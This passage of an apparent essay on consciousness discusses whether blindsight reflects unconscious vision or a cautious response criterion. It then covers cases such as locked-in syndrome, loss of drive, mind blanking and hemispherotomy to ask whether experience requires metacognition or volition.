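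Derrien and colleagues also describe a disputed condition called blindsense, in which patients can feel that something is there but do no better than chance when they have to detect or identify it. Garric's group found it in about half of their patients by giving them a scale that included "I felt something" as well as "I saw something". This is puzzling because a person whose feelings reliably track an object should be able to use them to do better than chance. Derrien and colleagues agree that blindsense needs further confirmation.

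Blindsight is also much cruder than its reputation suggests. Phillips points out that a patient couldn't recognise a glass of water in his blind field, so his failure to reach for it when thirsty can't be put down to a lack of consciousness alone, as it often is. D.B. could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he had probably distinguished the X from the O by the angles of their parts. G.Y. could tell red from blue 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent if he kept his eyes shut until the colour was already on the screen. Apparently he had been detecting how strongly a sudden change stood out, not seeing colours.

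### How caution can look like blindness

Suppose a patient's visual signal is weak, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1. A spot appears on half the trials, and she says whether she saw it. On trials that have a spot, she says "seen" 69 per cent of the time if her criterion is neutral (c = 0), but only 16 per cent of the time if it is strict (c = 1.5), although her signal is equally strong in both cases.

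In a two-interval version of the task, the spot appears in one of two intervals on every trial, and she has to choose which. She picks the interval with the stronger signal, even if neither signal is strong enough for her to say "seen", so her criterion no longer matters. The proportion she gets right is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion, and the √2 accounts for the random noise that both intervals add to the comparison. With a d′ of 1, she is right 76 per cent of the time.

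| Criterion (c), with d′ = 1 | Says "seen" when there is a spot | Says "seen" when there is none | Correct yes–no answers | Correct choices between two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 57% | 76% |
| 1.867 | 9% | 1% | 54% | 76% |

With a criterion of 1.5, she denies seeing about five spots in six and then picks the right interval three times out of four. Someone who saw only these results could easily diagnose blindsight. The bottom row uses a criterion that researchers measured in G.Y.

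A strict criterion can have nothing to do with experience. Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, imagines paying someone $1 each time she correctly says that something appeared and fining her $100 each time she says so wrongly. She would soon deny seeing almost everything, but few people would conclude that the money had affected her consciousness. Campion, Latto and Smith argued in 1983 that blindsight is only poor vision combined with a shift to a stricter criterion.

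The arithmetic shows only that their explanation is possible. The patient in the example would have given the same answers whether she had a faint experience of every spot she denied seeing or of none of them.

### Still and moving targets

If caution is the whole explanation, G.Y.'s sensitivity should be the same in both kinds of task once the experimenter allows for his criterion. Choosing between two intervals gives a person two signals to compare, so d′ in that task should be √2, or about 1.41, times d′ in a yes–no task. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this in 1997. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that the rule held in G.Y.'s sighted field but failed for still targets in his blind field, where he did better at choosing between intervals than his yes–no answers predicted, even after the correction for caution.

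The following year, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey tested him with still and moving targets. The rule also held in his blind field for moving targets, so a strict criterion could explain why he denied seeing them. His criterion was close to 2 in the yes–no task and close to 0 when he had to choose.

The result for still targets looks like evidence of an unconscious signal that G.Y. can use to choose between intervals but not to say whether anything was there. But Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested another explanation, that his criterion for still targets is unstable. A criterion that varies from trial to trial makes yes–no answers less consistent, so sensitivity looks lower than it is. If the criterion varies as much as the signal does, a true d′ of 1 looks like 0.71. Choices between intervals are unaffected because they do not depend on the criterion.

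Phillips accepts this explanation and offers a reason for the inconsistency. People judge whether a line is vertical more consistently than whether it is at an unfamiliar angle, such as 13 degrees, because they spend their lives noticing whether things are upright. G.Y. relies on his sighted field in everyday life, so he has had little practice at judging still objects on his blind side and has no settled standard for them.

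Michel and Lau object that this should make G.Y.'s criterion unstable for moving objects as well. Phillips suggests that residual awareness of movement may be an exception, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that patients use movement on their blind side more than still objects. They propose instead that experience keeps a criterion steady. A person who sees a target can say yes when she sees it. G.Y. does not see the still targets, so he has to keep guessing how strong a hunch must be before he says yes. Their proposal fits the difference between still and moving targets better than Phillips's account does, though it is just as speculative.

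### Bets and reversed answers

Other researchers tried to avoid the word "seen". In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had G.Y. bet on his answers, reasoning that a person who knows he has seen something will bet money on his answer. He was right on 70 per cent of trials in a yes–no task but made the best bet on only 48 per cent. They took this as objective evidence that he was unaware of what he had detected.

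Schurger and Sher replied that G.Y. may simply have disliked losing. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of an answer will gain on average from an even bet, but if losing a pound bothers her twice as much as winning one pleases her, she will keep her stake low. Low bets can therefore come from caution about money, just as saying "not seen" can come from caution about answers. The payoffs were also a problem, because G.Y. would have done best by betting high every time. He could have done that without any idea which of his answers were right, so perfect betting would not have been evidence of awareness.

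A later experiment answers part of this criticism. In 2011 Persaud and a larger group, which included Lau, used weaker targets on G.Y.'s sighted side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the sighted side and 3 per cent on the blind side. But he placed high bets equally often on both, so, as Michel and Lau point out, a special fear of losing on the blind side cannot explain the results. His insight was worse on the blind side, where his high bets were a poorer guide to his accuracy. He seemed to know that he generally did well there without knowing which answers were right.

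G.Y.'s insight on the blind side was poor but apparently still better than chance. If he had no experience of those targets, then some monitoring can occur without experience. If he experienced them faintly, his case doesn't show experience without monitoring, because he still had some insight. It is also unclear how closely confidence follows experience in general. *Working Memory and Consciousness* cites an experiment by Jachs and colleagues in which people's awareness of a stimulus strongly affected how well they identified it but affected their confidence much less.

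Persaud and Cowey also asked G.Y. to say whether the upper or lower part of his visual field did *not* contain a striped pattern. On his sighted side, he got better at this as the pattern became clearer. On his blind side, when the pattern was at its clearest, he wrongly picked its actual position 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to pick it (64 per cent). They argued that he could have reversed his answers if he had been conscious of the pattern. Phillips replies that G.Y. may have chosen the position with the stronger signal as usual, and switched only when he was prepared to say he had seen something, which his strict criterion would have made very rare. This explanation is plausible, but a person who saw nothing and followed a hunch could have made the same mistakes.

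### Ko and Lau's model

Even if G.Y.'s criterion explains his answers, we still need to explain why it is so strict. In 2012 Ko and Lau proposed that his brain never adjusted it after the injury. Suppose that before an accident, signals from a target were on average 4 units stronger than background noise, and the criterion for detecting a target was halfway, at 2. The person would detect about 98 per cent of targets. Now suppose the injury reduces the difference to 1 unit. The best criterion would be 0.5, but if it stays at 2, it is 1.5 units too high. The person would then detect only 16 per cent of targets, like the strict observer in the earlier example.

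On this view, the patient's visual signals are weak, and his brain still relies on an outdated model of them. He would do much better if the model accounted for how weak they are. This counts as a failure of metacognition in a broad sense, although the patient does not have to reflect on anything.

Ko and Lau also built a simple computer model that adjusts its criterion by learning from one trial to the next. After a gradual loss of sensitivity, the criterion settled at a suitable new level. After a sudden, dramatic loss, it never settled. This matches Azzopardi and Cowey's suggestion that G.Y.'s criterion was unstable.

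Phillips calls the model a valuable proof of concept but has several doubts about it. Ko and Lau have not shown that the brain uses their learning rule. During the simulations the criterion sometimes became infinite or undefined, and the wobble may come largely from how the programmers handled this. He also questions the idea of a leftover cut-off, which assumes that a weaker signal is different from a noisier one. If people judge how likely a target is to be there, and not how strong their signal is, the two may not differ.

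The model also doesn't settle the main question, which is whether a cut-off that is too high would make a patient deny experiences he has or prevent him from having them.

### Lost monitoring, lost vision or faint sight

Higher-order theorists usually say that the injury in blindsight prevents higher-order representations. *HMeta-d*, a paper about measuring metacognition, finds it plausible that patients lose both insight and visual experience because the injury disrupts these representations. But the injury is at the back of the brain, while higher-order theorists usually place the representations at the front. Ko and Lau's proposal addresses this difficulty, because an undamaged front of the brain could still misread signals that had suddenly become weaker. Derrien and colleagues also mention scans in which part of the frontal cortex was active during type 2 blindsight but not during type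 1. Higher-order theorists would expect this, but the activity may have been involved in noticing and reporting the feeling in type 2 blindsight rather than producing it.

A first-order theorist can say that the patients have lost the vision itself. In Lamme's theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and experience begins only when they loop back. Signals that bypass the damage could still produce the forward sweep. In macaques without a primary visual cortex, 20 to 30 per cent of cells in the neighbouring visual areas still respond. So G.Y. could guess correctly without seeing anything, which would explain his poor insight.

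Lamme's account has more trouble with type 2 blindsight, because even a vague experience should be impossible if signals can't loop back to the damaged area. Phillips mentions two patients, G.N. and F.B., who have completely lost the part of the primary visual cortex that served their blind field. Both nearly always say they see things there, and they can draw what they see. Lamme could reply that loops between surviving areas are sometimes enough for experience. Derrien and colleagues consider a version of that reply but say there is no evidence yet that such loops survive in these patients. They prefer a version of global workspace theory, in which visual signals guide guesses locally without reaching the rest of the brain.

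Higher-order and first-order theorists can both explain a patient's unconscious vision, and they predict the same answers from him, so his answers cannot show which theory is right. Comparing the blind and sighted sides of G.Y.'s visual field cannot show this either, because his injury changed both his vision and his insight into it.

Phillips thinks the patients do have faint and very unusual visual experiences, so neither explanation is needed. His best evidence is that their denials depend on the question. Stoerig and Barth asked G.Y. to press a button when he *saw* a bright light, and he pressed it almost only for lights near the centre or along the border of his sighted field. When they asked him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of his blind field. Another patient, S.L., called some answers guesses when her only alternative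 was "seen". When Mazzi and colleagues gave her four options, she described some of these guesses as involving a "weak experience", and she did no better than chance on trials where she reported no experience. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a third patient, G.R., and Phillips reports that her above-chance answers also seemed to come with vague experiences.

G.Y. also describes moving objects in ways that sound visual, comparing them to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and to a mouse under a blanket. Healthy people say similar things when two nearby discs flash in quick succession and they see movement between the discs without seeing anything move. If that is all G.Y. experiences on his blind side, he understandably doesn't call it seeing. Phillips adds that G.Y. has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and that researchers fly him around the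 world because he seems to see without awareness.

### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something on their blind side, but they deny that this awareness explains the correct guesses. A vague feeling that something happened wouldn't tell G.Y. whether a line was horizontal or vertical. They also say Phillips leaves out part of S.L.'s results. S.L. did no better than chance in four of her five tasks, even though she reported awareness on more than half of the trials. D.B. sometimes did better when the experimenters set up the test so that he reported no experience at all.

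Phillips could reply that a vague feeling is sometimes enough to guess correctly. When D.B. had to tell red from green, he said "green" if he had a stronger feeling that something was there and "red" if he felt nothing. This explains how a person can name a colour without seeing it. The explanation is harder to extend to every task, especially when the patient reports no feeling at all.

The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering. Michel and Lau think there may be a second, perceptual criterion, which a signal has to pass before the person experiences anything. They note that brain cells that respond to elephants probably fire now and then when no elephant is around, yet we do not see a faint elephant each time. The fine of $100 would change only the rule for answering. But some illusions, such as one where extra beeps make a single flash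 of light look like two, seem to change what people see, and these too show up mainly as a change in c.

Phillips replies that his explanation is simpler because it needs only one signal and one criterion. That argument would be stronger if nothing else called for a perceptual criterion, but the illusions give some reason to think one is needed. Michel and Lau also ask what result could persuade a sceptic that experience differs between two conditions with the same sensitivity. No result could if every change in criterion affects only the answer. But they concede that a person's answers alone cannot show which of the two criteria has changed, so their own view is equally hard to confirm by counting how often G.Y. says "seen".

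Experiments on healthy people have not settled the matter. In 2006 Lau and Passingham showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a second shape that partly masked it. People identified the first shape equally accurately when the delay between the shapes was 33 or 104 milliseconds, but at the shorter delay they said less often that they had seen it. Jannati and Di Lollo found that this was because the two shapes merge into one at 33 milliseconds but look separate at 104. People could answer correctly from the merged shape, but they were understandably less willing to say that they had seen the first one. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* says that early claims to have produced blindsight in healthy people have proved difficult to replicate.

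Phillips is probably right about much of what G.Y. does with moving objects, since G.Y. sometimes says that he sees them, and a strict criterion for reporting awareness can explain why he says at other times that he doesn't. The case for unconscious vision is stronger, though not conclusive, for faint, still targets, where he almost never reports awareness.

### What blindsight can and cannot test

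If type 1 blindsight is unconscious vision, then a perception can guide a deliberate choice without being conscious. Higher-order theorists need this for the first step of their argument. It would support the view that each mental state must meet some condition to be conscious. For a perception, that condition could be awareness of the perception, as Rosenthal thinks, or signals looping back through the visual areas, as Lamme thinks.

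If Phillips is right, higher-order theorists lose one of their favourite examples of unconscious perception, but that doesn't refute their theory. G.Y. would have faint experiences but little idea which of his answers were correct, which would be further evidence that experience doesn't require *accurate* confidence. Rosenthal could still say that G.Y. is faintly aware of seeing something, and it is hard to see how G.Y. could press a button to report his awareness if he weren't.

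Blindsight is much less relevant to whether a *being* without metacognition could have experiences. G.Y. sees normally on his left, and he can tell experimenters what he is aware of and place sensible bets on what he sees there. At worst, he has lost one kind of content from part of his visual field, along with much of his insight into that part. Affective blindsight, in which patients react to emotional faces they say they can't see, is limited in the same way. T.N., who lost his primary visual cortex on both sides, once walked down a corridor without help and avoided the obstacles. Even if he didn't consciously see them, he presumably still had other experiences, such as hearing his own footsteps.

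## Volition: experience without action, drive or a sense of control

G.Y. has to press a button to tell experimenters what he is aware of, and a person who never acted could easily be mistaken for one who experiences nothing. Bodily control, drive and the sense of agency can fail separately. A paralysed man may badly want to move but be unable to, some patients with brain damage can move but never feel like it, and other people act but feel that someone else is doing it. It is harder to find a conscious person who has lost selection, the ability to settle on one act rather than another. Some theorists think consciousness evolved to make selection possible.

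### Paralysed and awake

Curare is a plant poison that paralyses the body by blocking signals from nerves to muscles. Anaesthetists began using it in the 1940s without knowing whether it also dulled the mind. An American doctor named Smith worried that surgeons might operate on patients who were paralysed but awake, so he tested it on himself. Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* dates the experiment to 10 January 1946. His colleagues gave him a purified extract, recorded his brain waves and stood by to put a tube into his windpipe. Smith became unable to move or breathe unaided, but he stayed conscious and could later describe what had happened around him.

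The results, published in 1947, also count against the behaviourist John B. Watson's idea that thinking consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles, because Smith went on thinking after his speech muscles had stopped working.

Smith's paralysis was brief, but people with locked-in syndrome may be paralysed for years. The injury is usually in the front of the pons, where it cuts the fibres that carry commands to the muscles. It spares the tissue further back whose destruction causes coma. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this condition by blinking his left eyelid. People can therefore stay conscious without being able to move, though Smith and Bauby could both still decide to try.

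### Following commands in a scanner

Some patients who seem unconscious can decide things too. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a head injury. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The two tasks increased blood flow in different parts of her brain, and the patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers.

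Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. But the activity lasted about half a minute, until the researchers told her to rest, and a single word doesn't normally cause such long activity in someone who isn't trying to imagine anything.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for the same ability in 353 adults at six centres, using brain scans, electrical recordings or both. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands in their heads.

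The percentages that Bodien and colleagues report imply that about 28 of roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state passed, or one in five. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that the first large study had found about one in ten. *Can she hear me?* describes Bodien and colleagues' result as up to one in four patients with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness, the newer name for the vegetative state. That is a little too high, because more than half of the 60 had a diagnosis of "minimally conscious state minus", meaning they already showed some sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

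The exact proportion is uncertain because it ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across the six centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks. Results from scans and electrical recordings also agreed barely more often than by chance.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Of the 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) passed. Even among healthy volunteers, pass rates in earlier studies ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. Bodien and colleagues think the tasks require more memory and persistence than squeezing a hand, and the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

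Imagining a game of tennis on request, and continuing until told to stop, is an act of will. So patients who pass this test are exercising volition as well as experiencing something, even though they don't move. A patient who could hear and feel but could not will anything would fail, just as an unconscious patient would. Researchers can instead play speech and look for activity in the brain's language areas, which requires no effort from the patient. But *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts patients who show only this activity in a separate category, because the brain may process speech without the patient experiencing it.

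### People who never feel like doing anything

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who could move, speak and reason but hardly ever did so unless someone prompted them. Neurologists now call this auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. It usually follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, structures deep in the brain that help start actions.

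Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, took a few strokes and then stopped swimming. As he sank, he knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he didn't feel like kicking until he saw his daughter dive in after him. Doctors later found two tumours in his brain, one pressing on his basal ganglia. An 18-year-old woman with the same condition sat on a beach for hours as the shade moved away from her. She felt the heat but didn't move, and suffered second-degree burns.

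Such patients may stay in the same place all day without speaking. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* notes that outside stimulation can partly and briefly reverse this. When urged on, they pass tests of intelligence and memory, then go back to the couch. When doctors ask what they are thinking about, many say "nothing".

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a patient with an especially complete form of the condition who was followed for three years. He was 26 when his heart stopped after a heroin overdose. After 15 days in a coma, he did not talk or start any activity by himself. He never complained, though he agreed that he was ill and had trouble with his voice and memory. When asked directly, he said that his mind was completely empty and that he had no feelings. He said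 he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation, but his doctors never managed to provoke any.

Three years later LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping. He reported more feelings and more mental activity, and he had started dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent. But he still found it very hard to plan anything complicated, and he still did poorly on tests of planning and mental flexibility. Drive can apparently return while the ability to organise actions remains badly impaired.

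These patients come closer than most to having neither drive nor emotion. A retired teacher with the condition said her nephew's death was tragic and would once have devastated her, but was not such a big deal now. She was conscious and could describe what she had lost. It is less certain that she felt nothing at all, and nobody reports whether the woman on the beach found the heat unpleasant.

### Dreams without much drive

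If patients have no thoughts because they cannot start any, their minds might be less empty in dreams, which seem to start by themselves. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* with 13 patients and 13 healthy people. Only six of the patients reported a complete mental blank while awake, and one reported a partial blank, so a loss of drive does not always come with an empty mind.

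When the researchers woke the patients from REM sleep, the stage in which vivid dreams are most common, four (31 per cent) reported something, compared with 92 per cent of the healthy people. The patients' dreams were short, plain and without emotion. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) mentions one patient who dreamed of shaving and another who dreamed of writing, activities that neither did in daily life without prompting.

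Only two of the four dreamers had a mental blank in the daytime, but their dreams suggest that someone who starts almost no thoughts of his own can still have experiences that nobody has prompted. The patients who reported no dreams may not have had any, or they may have lacked the drive to search their memories for them.

### What "empty" means

If a patient answers "nothing" when asked what he is thinking, this shows at most that he has no thoughts. He may still feel the cushions behind his back and hear the traffic. The woman on the beach felt the heat, though she presumably had few thoughts.

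Asking these patients about their emptiness also changes it. They become more alert when someone speaks to them, so they describe the emptiness when it is least complete. Their reports of the preceding hours depend on memory, and uneventful hours are hard to remember. Their experience may lapse between prompts, and that would be some evidence that people need drive, or an outside substitute for it, to stay conscious. But we cannot tell from a patient's answers whether experience stopped or was just uneventful.

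Healthy people have short blanks as well. In *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) gave 62 volunteers a tedious task in which they pressed a button for every digit or face except a 3 or a smiling face. About once a minute, the task stopped and the volunteers said what had been on their minds just before. In 16 per cent of these reports, they said their minds had been blank, a figure that includes a few answers of "don't remember".

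In the five seconds before a "blank" answer, people were slower and missed more of the digits and faces than when they were concentrating or daydreaming. A brain wave that normally appears about half a second after a picture, and that some researchers take as a sign of conscious perception, was no longer clearly present. A computer program could use brain signals to distinguish whether people were looking at a digit or a face when they were concentrating or daydreaming, but not when their minds were blank.

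Munoz-Musat and colleagues conclude that a blank may be a real gap in the contents of consciousness. In the Paris Brain Institute's *Not Thinking About Anything* (2025), one of them, Lionel Naccache, compares experience to a mosaic with missing tiles. He takes these gaps to be brief periods of unconsciousness in someone who is awake.

His claim has some support, because the blank periods differed from daydreaming on several measures. But the missing wave is weak evidence, because it may have more to do with preparing to report a picture than with experiencing it. During blank periods, people also missed fewer than 20 per cent of the pictures that required a press. They may have seen the pictures without counting this as something on their minds. Or they may have kept pressing in rhythm without seeing much, which would usually have been correct, since eight out of nine pictures called for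 a press.

*How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?* points out that someone may also be unable to say what she was thinking simply because she has forgotten it. In *Phenomenology of the stream of thought*, about 5 per cent of descriptions suggested a blank mind, yet the people who gave them still rated how their thoughts had been moving. Some may have answered only because the question was on the form, but others may have had thoughts whose content they could no longer recall.

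Even if some blanks are complete gaps, they don't show that experience requires drive. The volunteers were often sleepy, and Munoz-Musat and colleagues suggest that parts of the brain may briefly slip towards sleep. Sleepiness reduces drive, attention and wakefulness together.

### Silence that patients later described

People with akinetic mutism lie awake with their eyes open but do not speak or move on purpose, although they are not paralysed. They are less active than LD, and prompting often fails to get them to act. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* links the condition to damage in the anterior cingulate on one or both sides. But Roger lost almost all of his anterior cingulate and kept speaking, so damage there on a scan is not enough to conclude that someone has lost the will to act.

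Observers can only guess what patients experience while the condition lasts, but a few patients recover and describe it. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell silent after a stroke on the inner surface of her left frontal lobe. About a month later, when she could talk again, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply. She recalled that she had "nothing to say", that her mind had been empty and that nothing had mattered.

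Her account is probably the best human evidence that experience can continue with almost no drive. She might have filled in some of her memories after she recovered, but it's hard to see how she could remember following conversations if she had experienced nothing at the time. Following a conversation also involves keeping track of who is speaking, so she may have kept some control over her attention. Patients who remember nothing of their silence provide little evidence either way, since they may have been unconscious or may have been conscious but stored no memories.

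### Acting without feeling in control

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control. A man might say that his fingers pick up a pen and write, but that someone else is moving them. He feels the pen and sees the words appear, and his movements may look normal, but he lacks the sense that he is the one writing.

The psychologist Chris Frith proposed that the brain normally predicts the sensations its commands will cause, and that a movement feels alien when this prediction goes wrong. That would also explain why most people can't tickle themselves. In an experiment published in 2000, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Frith and others had people stroke their own palms with a device or let an experimenter do it. Most people found their own touch less tickly, but patients who heard voices or felt that others controlled them rated the two about the same. If Frith is right, losing the prediction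 weakens the sense of agency without weakening the sensation of touch.

In anarchic hand, one hand carries out purposeful acts that the patient does not intend, such as undoing a shirt button that the other hand has just fastened. The condition can follow damage to the frontal lobes or to the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Patients usually know that the hand is theirs and don't attribute its movements to someone else, but they may have to hold it down with the other hand.

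In both conditions the person experiences the unwanted act, often with alarm. So feeling in control of an action is a content condition. It is not a per-state condition on experience in general, since hearing thunder doesn't feel like something one does. But the woman who restrains her hand feels in control of her other hand, and the man who complains that someone else is writing usually feels that the complaint is his own. Neither case shows that a being could have experiences without ever having had a sense of agency.

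### Theories that tie consciousness to action

Merker holds that consciousness exists to help an animal decide what to do next, and none of these patients has clearly lost the ability to decide. Smith's paralysis is compatible with this view because he could choose to move a finger even though it would not move. Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient is harder to explain because she seems to have followed conversations without choosing to do anything about them. Merker could say that the machinery for choosing was still running but did not favor any action, or that turning her attention to one speaker rather than another was itself a choice.

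Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed a different link between experience and action in their 2001 sensorimotor theory. They argued that seeing consists in knowing how the light reaching your eyes would change if you moved. A plate at the other end of a table casts an oval image, but you see it as round because you know how the image would change if you stood up and leaned over the plate. The theory fits well with the finding that the blind people began to perceive objects only after they had controlled the camera themselves.

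The theory requires only knowledge of what movement would do, so a paralysed person can still see. But it also suggests that someone who had never moved could not have acquired that knowledge. The nearest thing to a test is a kitten experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised the kittens mostly in the dark and, during their hours of light, put them in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The passengers later failed to put out their paws when lowered towards a table, and did not avoid an apparent drop. After a couple of days of moving freely in the light, they behaved normally.

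So kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight, but the passengers may still have had visual experience. D.F.'s vision apparently guides her hand without visual experience, and a kitten might conversely have visual experience that doesn't guide its movements. The passengers could also move their eyes, heads and paws a little, as can most people severely paralysed from birth.

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that consciousness emerged along with "unlimited associative learning". An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of, say, a colour and a smell means food, discover a new action that gets the food, and then build further learning on what it has learned. They treat the ability as a sign that evolution had produced a conscious animal. An individual might lose much of it and stay conscious. Roger,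 for example, still has experiences despite his severe amnesia.

These theories may be right about why experience evolved, or about how young animals come to see the world as they do, without showing that a conscious being must keep choosing and acting. The mechanisms for deciding what to do may also run when there is nothing to do, as they perhaps do when someone watches a film. On the strongest action-based view, experience stops as soon as these mechanisms do. No case in the literature on paralysis or lost drive refutes this, but only because it is so hard to tell whether the mechanisms have stopped. If any shift of attention counts as selection, even one caused by a loud bang, then some selection was probably still occurring during any experience a patient can describe.

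### Weather Watchers and pure thinkers

Thought experiments can remove capacities that injured people still have. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather. They perceive, think, hope for rain and enjoy the sun, but they can't do anything about the weather and have no tendency to try. Strawson used them to argue that having a mind does not require any disposition to behave.

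Chalmers notes that these creatures still have desires and emotions, and so presumably some motivation. He therefore considers a more extreme version that perceives and thinks about the weather without any affect, action or motivation. He also describes pure thinkers, which have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. They resemble the medieval philosopher Avicenna's "flying man", who floats in empty space with no sensations and is still aware that he exists.

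Chalmers himself objects that a pure thinker, even if she does nothing with a body, seems to perform mental actions, such as judging that a proof works. She also seems to want to think about mathematics, or she would not bother. Perhaps she has only a brute disposition to think, with no desire behind it, but Chalmers isn't sure that this is possible.

The objection is much stronger for some kinds of thinking than for others. Someone working on a proof has to choose which step to try next and drop it if it leads nowhere. Such a thinker would have volition in a fairly rich sense, whether or not she had a body. But you don't choose to believe that it is raining when you see rain, and a tune can run through your head even though you want it to stop. A Weather Watcher whose beliefs all arose like the belief about rain would not obviously be doing anything.

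Chalmers also mentions a Weather Watcher that only perceives and does not think. If its attention never moved, or moved only when something bright appeared, it would perform no mental actions. As with the Vulcans, being able to imagine this creature doesn't show that it could exist, but human cases give the idea a little more support. Damasio and Van Hoesen's patient listened without wanting to answer, and the dreamer who saw himself shaving had probably not decided to dream about it. Anyone who believes that a creature must be able to choose in order to experience brightness would have to explain what choosing contributes once the brightness is there.

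### A hemisphere with nothing to do

To treat severe epilepsy in children, surgeons sometimes cut all the connections between the diseased part of the cortex, often an entire hemisphere, and the rest of the brain. In this operation, called hemispherotomy, they leave the isolated tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The tissue gets no signals from the senses, except in some cases from the nose, and it can't move anything, so if it thinks at all, it is a little like a pure thinker. The child lives on with the other hemisphere and can talk about her experiences, but she can't report anything that happens in the isolated one.

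Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked in 2020 whether such a hemisphere could be an "island of awareness". Two brain-imaging studies had given some reason to take the idea seriously. Both found that the isolated hemisphere kept much of its normal coordinated activity, and the larger study found this even in a network that is active when people daydream. But the same patterns of activity can persist in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

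Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed recordings of electrical brain activity from ten awake children, taken before surgery and between about six months and three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three.

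They looked mainly at how steeply the signal's power falls as its frequency rises, which they summarise as the spectral exponent. If the exponent is −2, activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second, and if it is −3, a thousandth. The exponent tends to be more negative in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. It stays close to its waking value in people with locked-in syndrome and in people who dream under ketamine, so it does not simply measure whether someone can respond.

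After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. Its value lay between those recorded in 44 healthy children during the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep. The opposite hemisphere still showed activity typical of wakefulness. The isolated cortex also produced large, slow waves of less than two cycles per second, but they were smaller and longer than in natural sleep. It lacked the short bursts of faster activity that normally accompany sleep and depend on the thalamus.

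Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious, because slow waves can occur during consciousness. People woken from the deepest non-REM sleep report no experience about 70 per cent of the time, but in many of the other cases they had been experiencing something. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have large slow waves while plainly awake and conscious. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss small areas of waking activity.

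If the isolated cortex is unconscious, its inability to act may not be the reason. Surgery also cut it off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. The opposite hemisphere lost its connections with the isolated cortex too, but kept those with the brainstem and thalamus, and showed no significant slowing of its waves. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the loss of signals from below is the main cause of the slow waves in the isolated cortex. Solms and Merker would expect this, but so would anyone who thinks the brainstem merely switches the cortex on.

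If the isolated cortex is conscious after all, it has experiences without controlling a body, though it might still direct its own thoughts. But because it developed in a child who could move, it could not show whether a being that had never acted would become conscious. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether the isolated cortex can tell familiar smells from unfamiliar ones in children where it still receives signals from the nose. Even if it can, it may do so without experience, as G.Y.'s brain perhaps does with faint, still targets.

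## Empathy and the understanding of other minds

An isolated hemisphere could not feel sorry for anyone, because it never finds out how anyone else is doing, but few theorists would think it unconscious for that reason. Several have, however, tied consciousness to a related capacity, mindreading. Some think mindreading is the *origin* of consciousness, because our ancestors became conscious in order to understand each other. Others think the two share a *mechanism*, so that your brain uses the same machinery to be aware of a cup and to work out that I am aware of it. Only a third view makes mindreading an existence condition, a *requirement* without which a being could have no experiences.

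### Predicting people and sharing experiences

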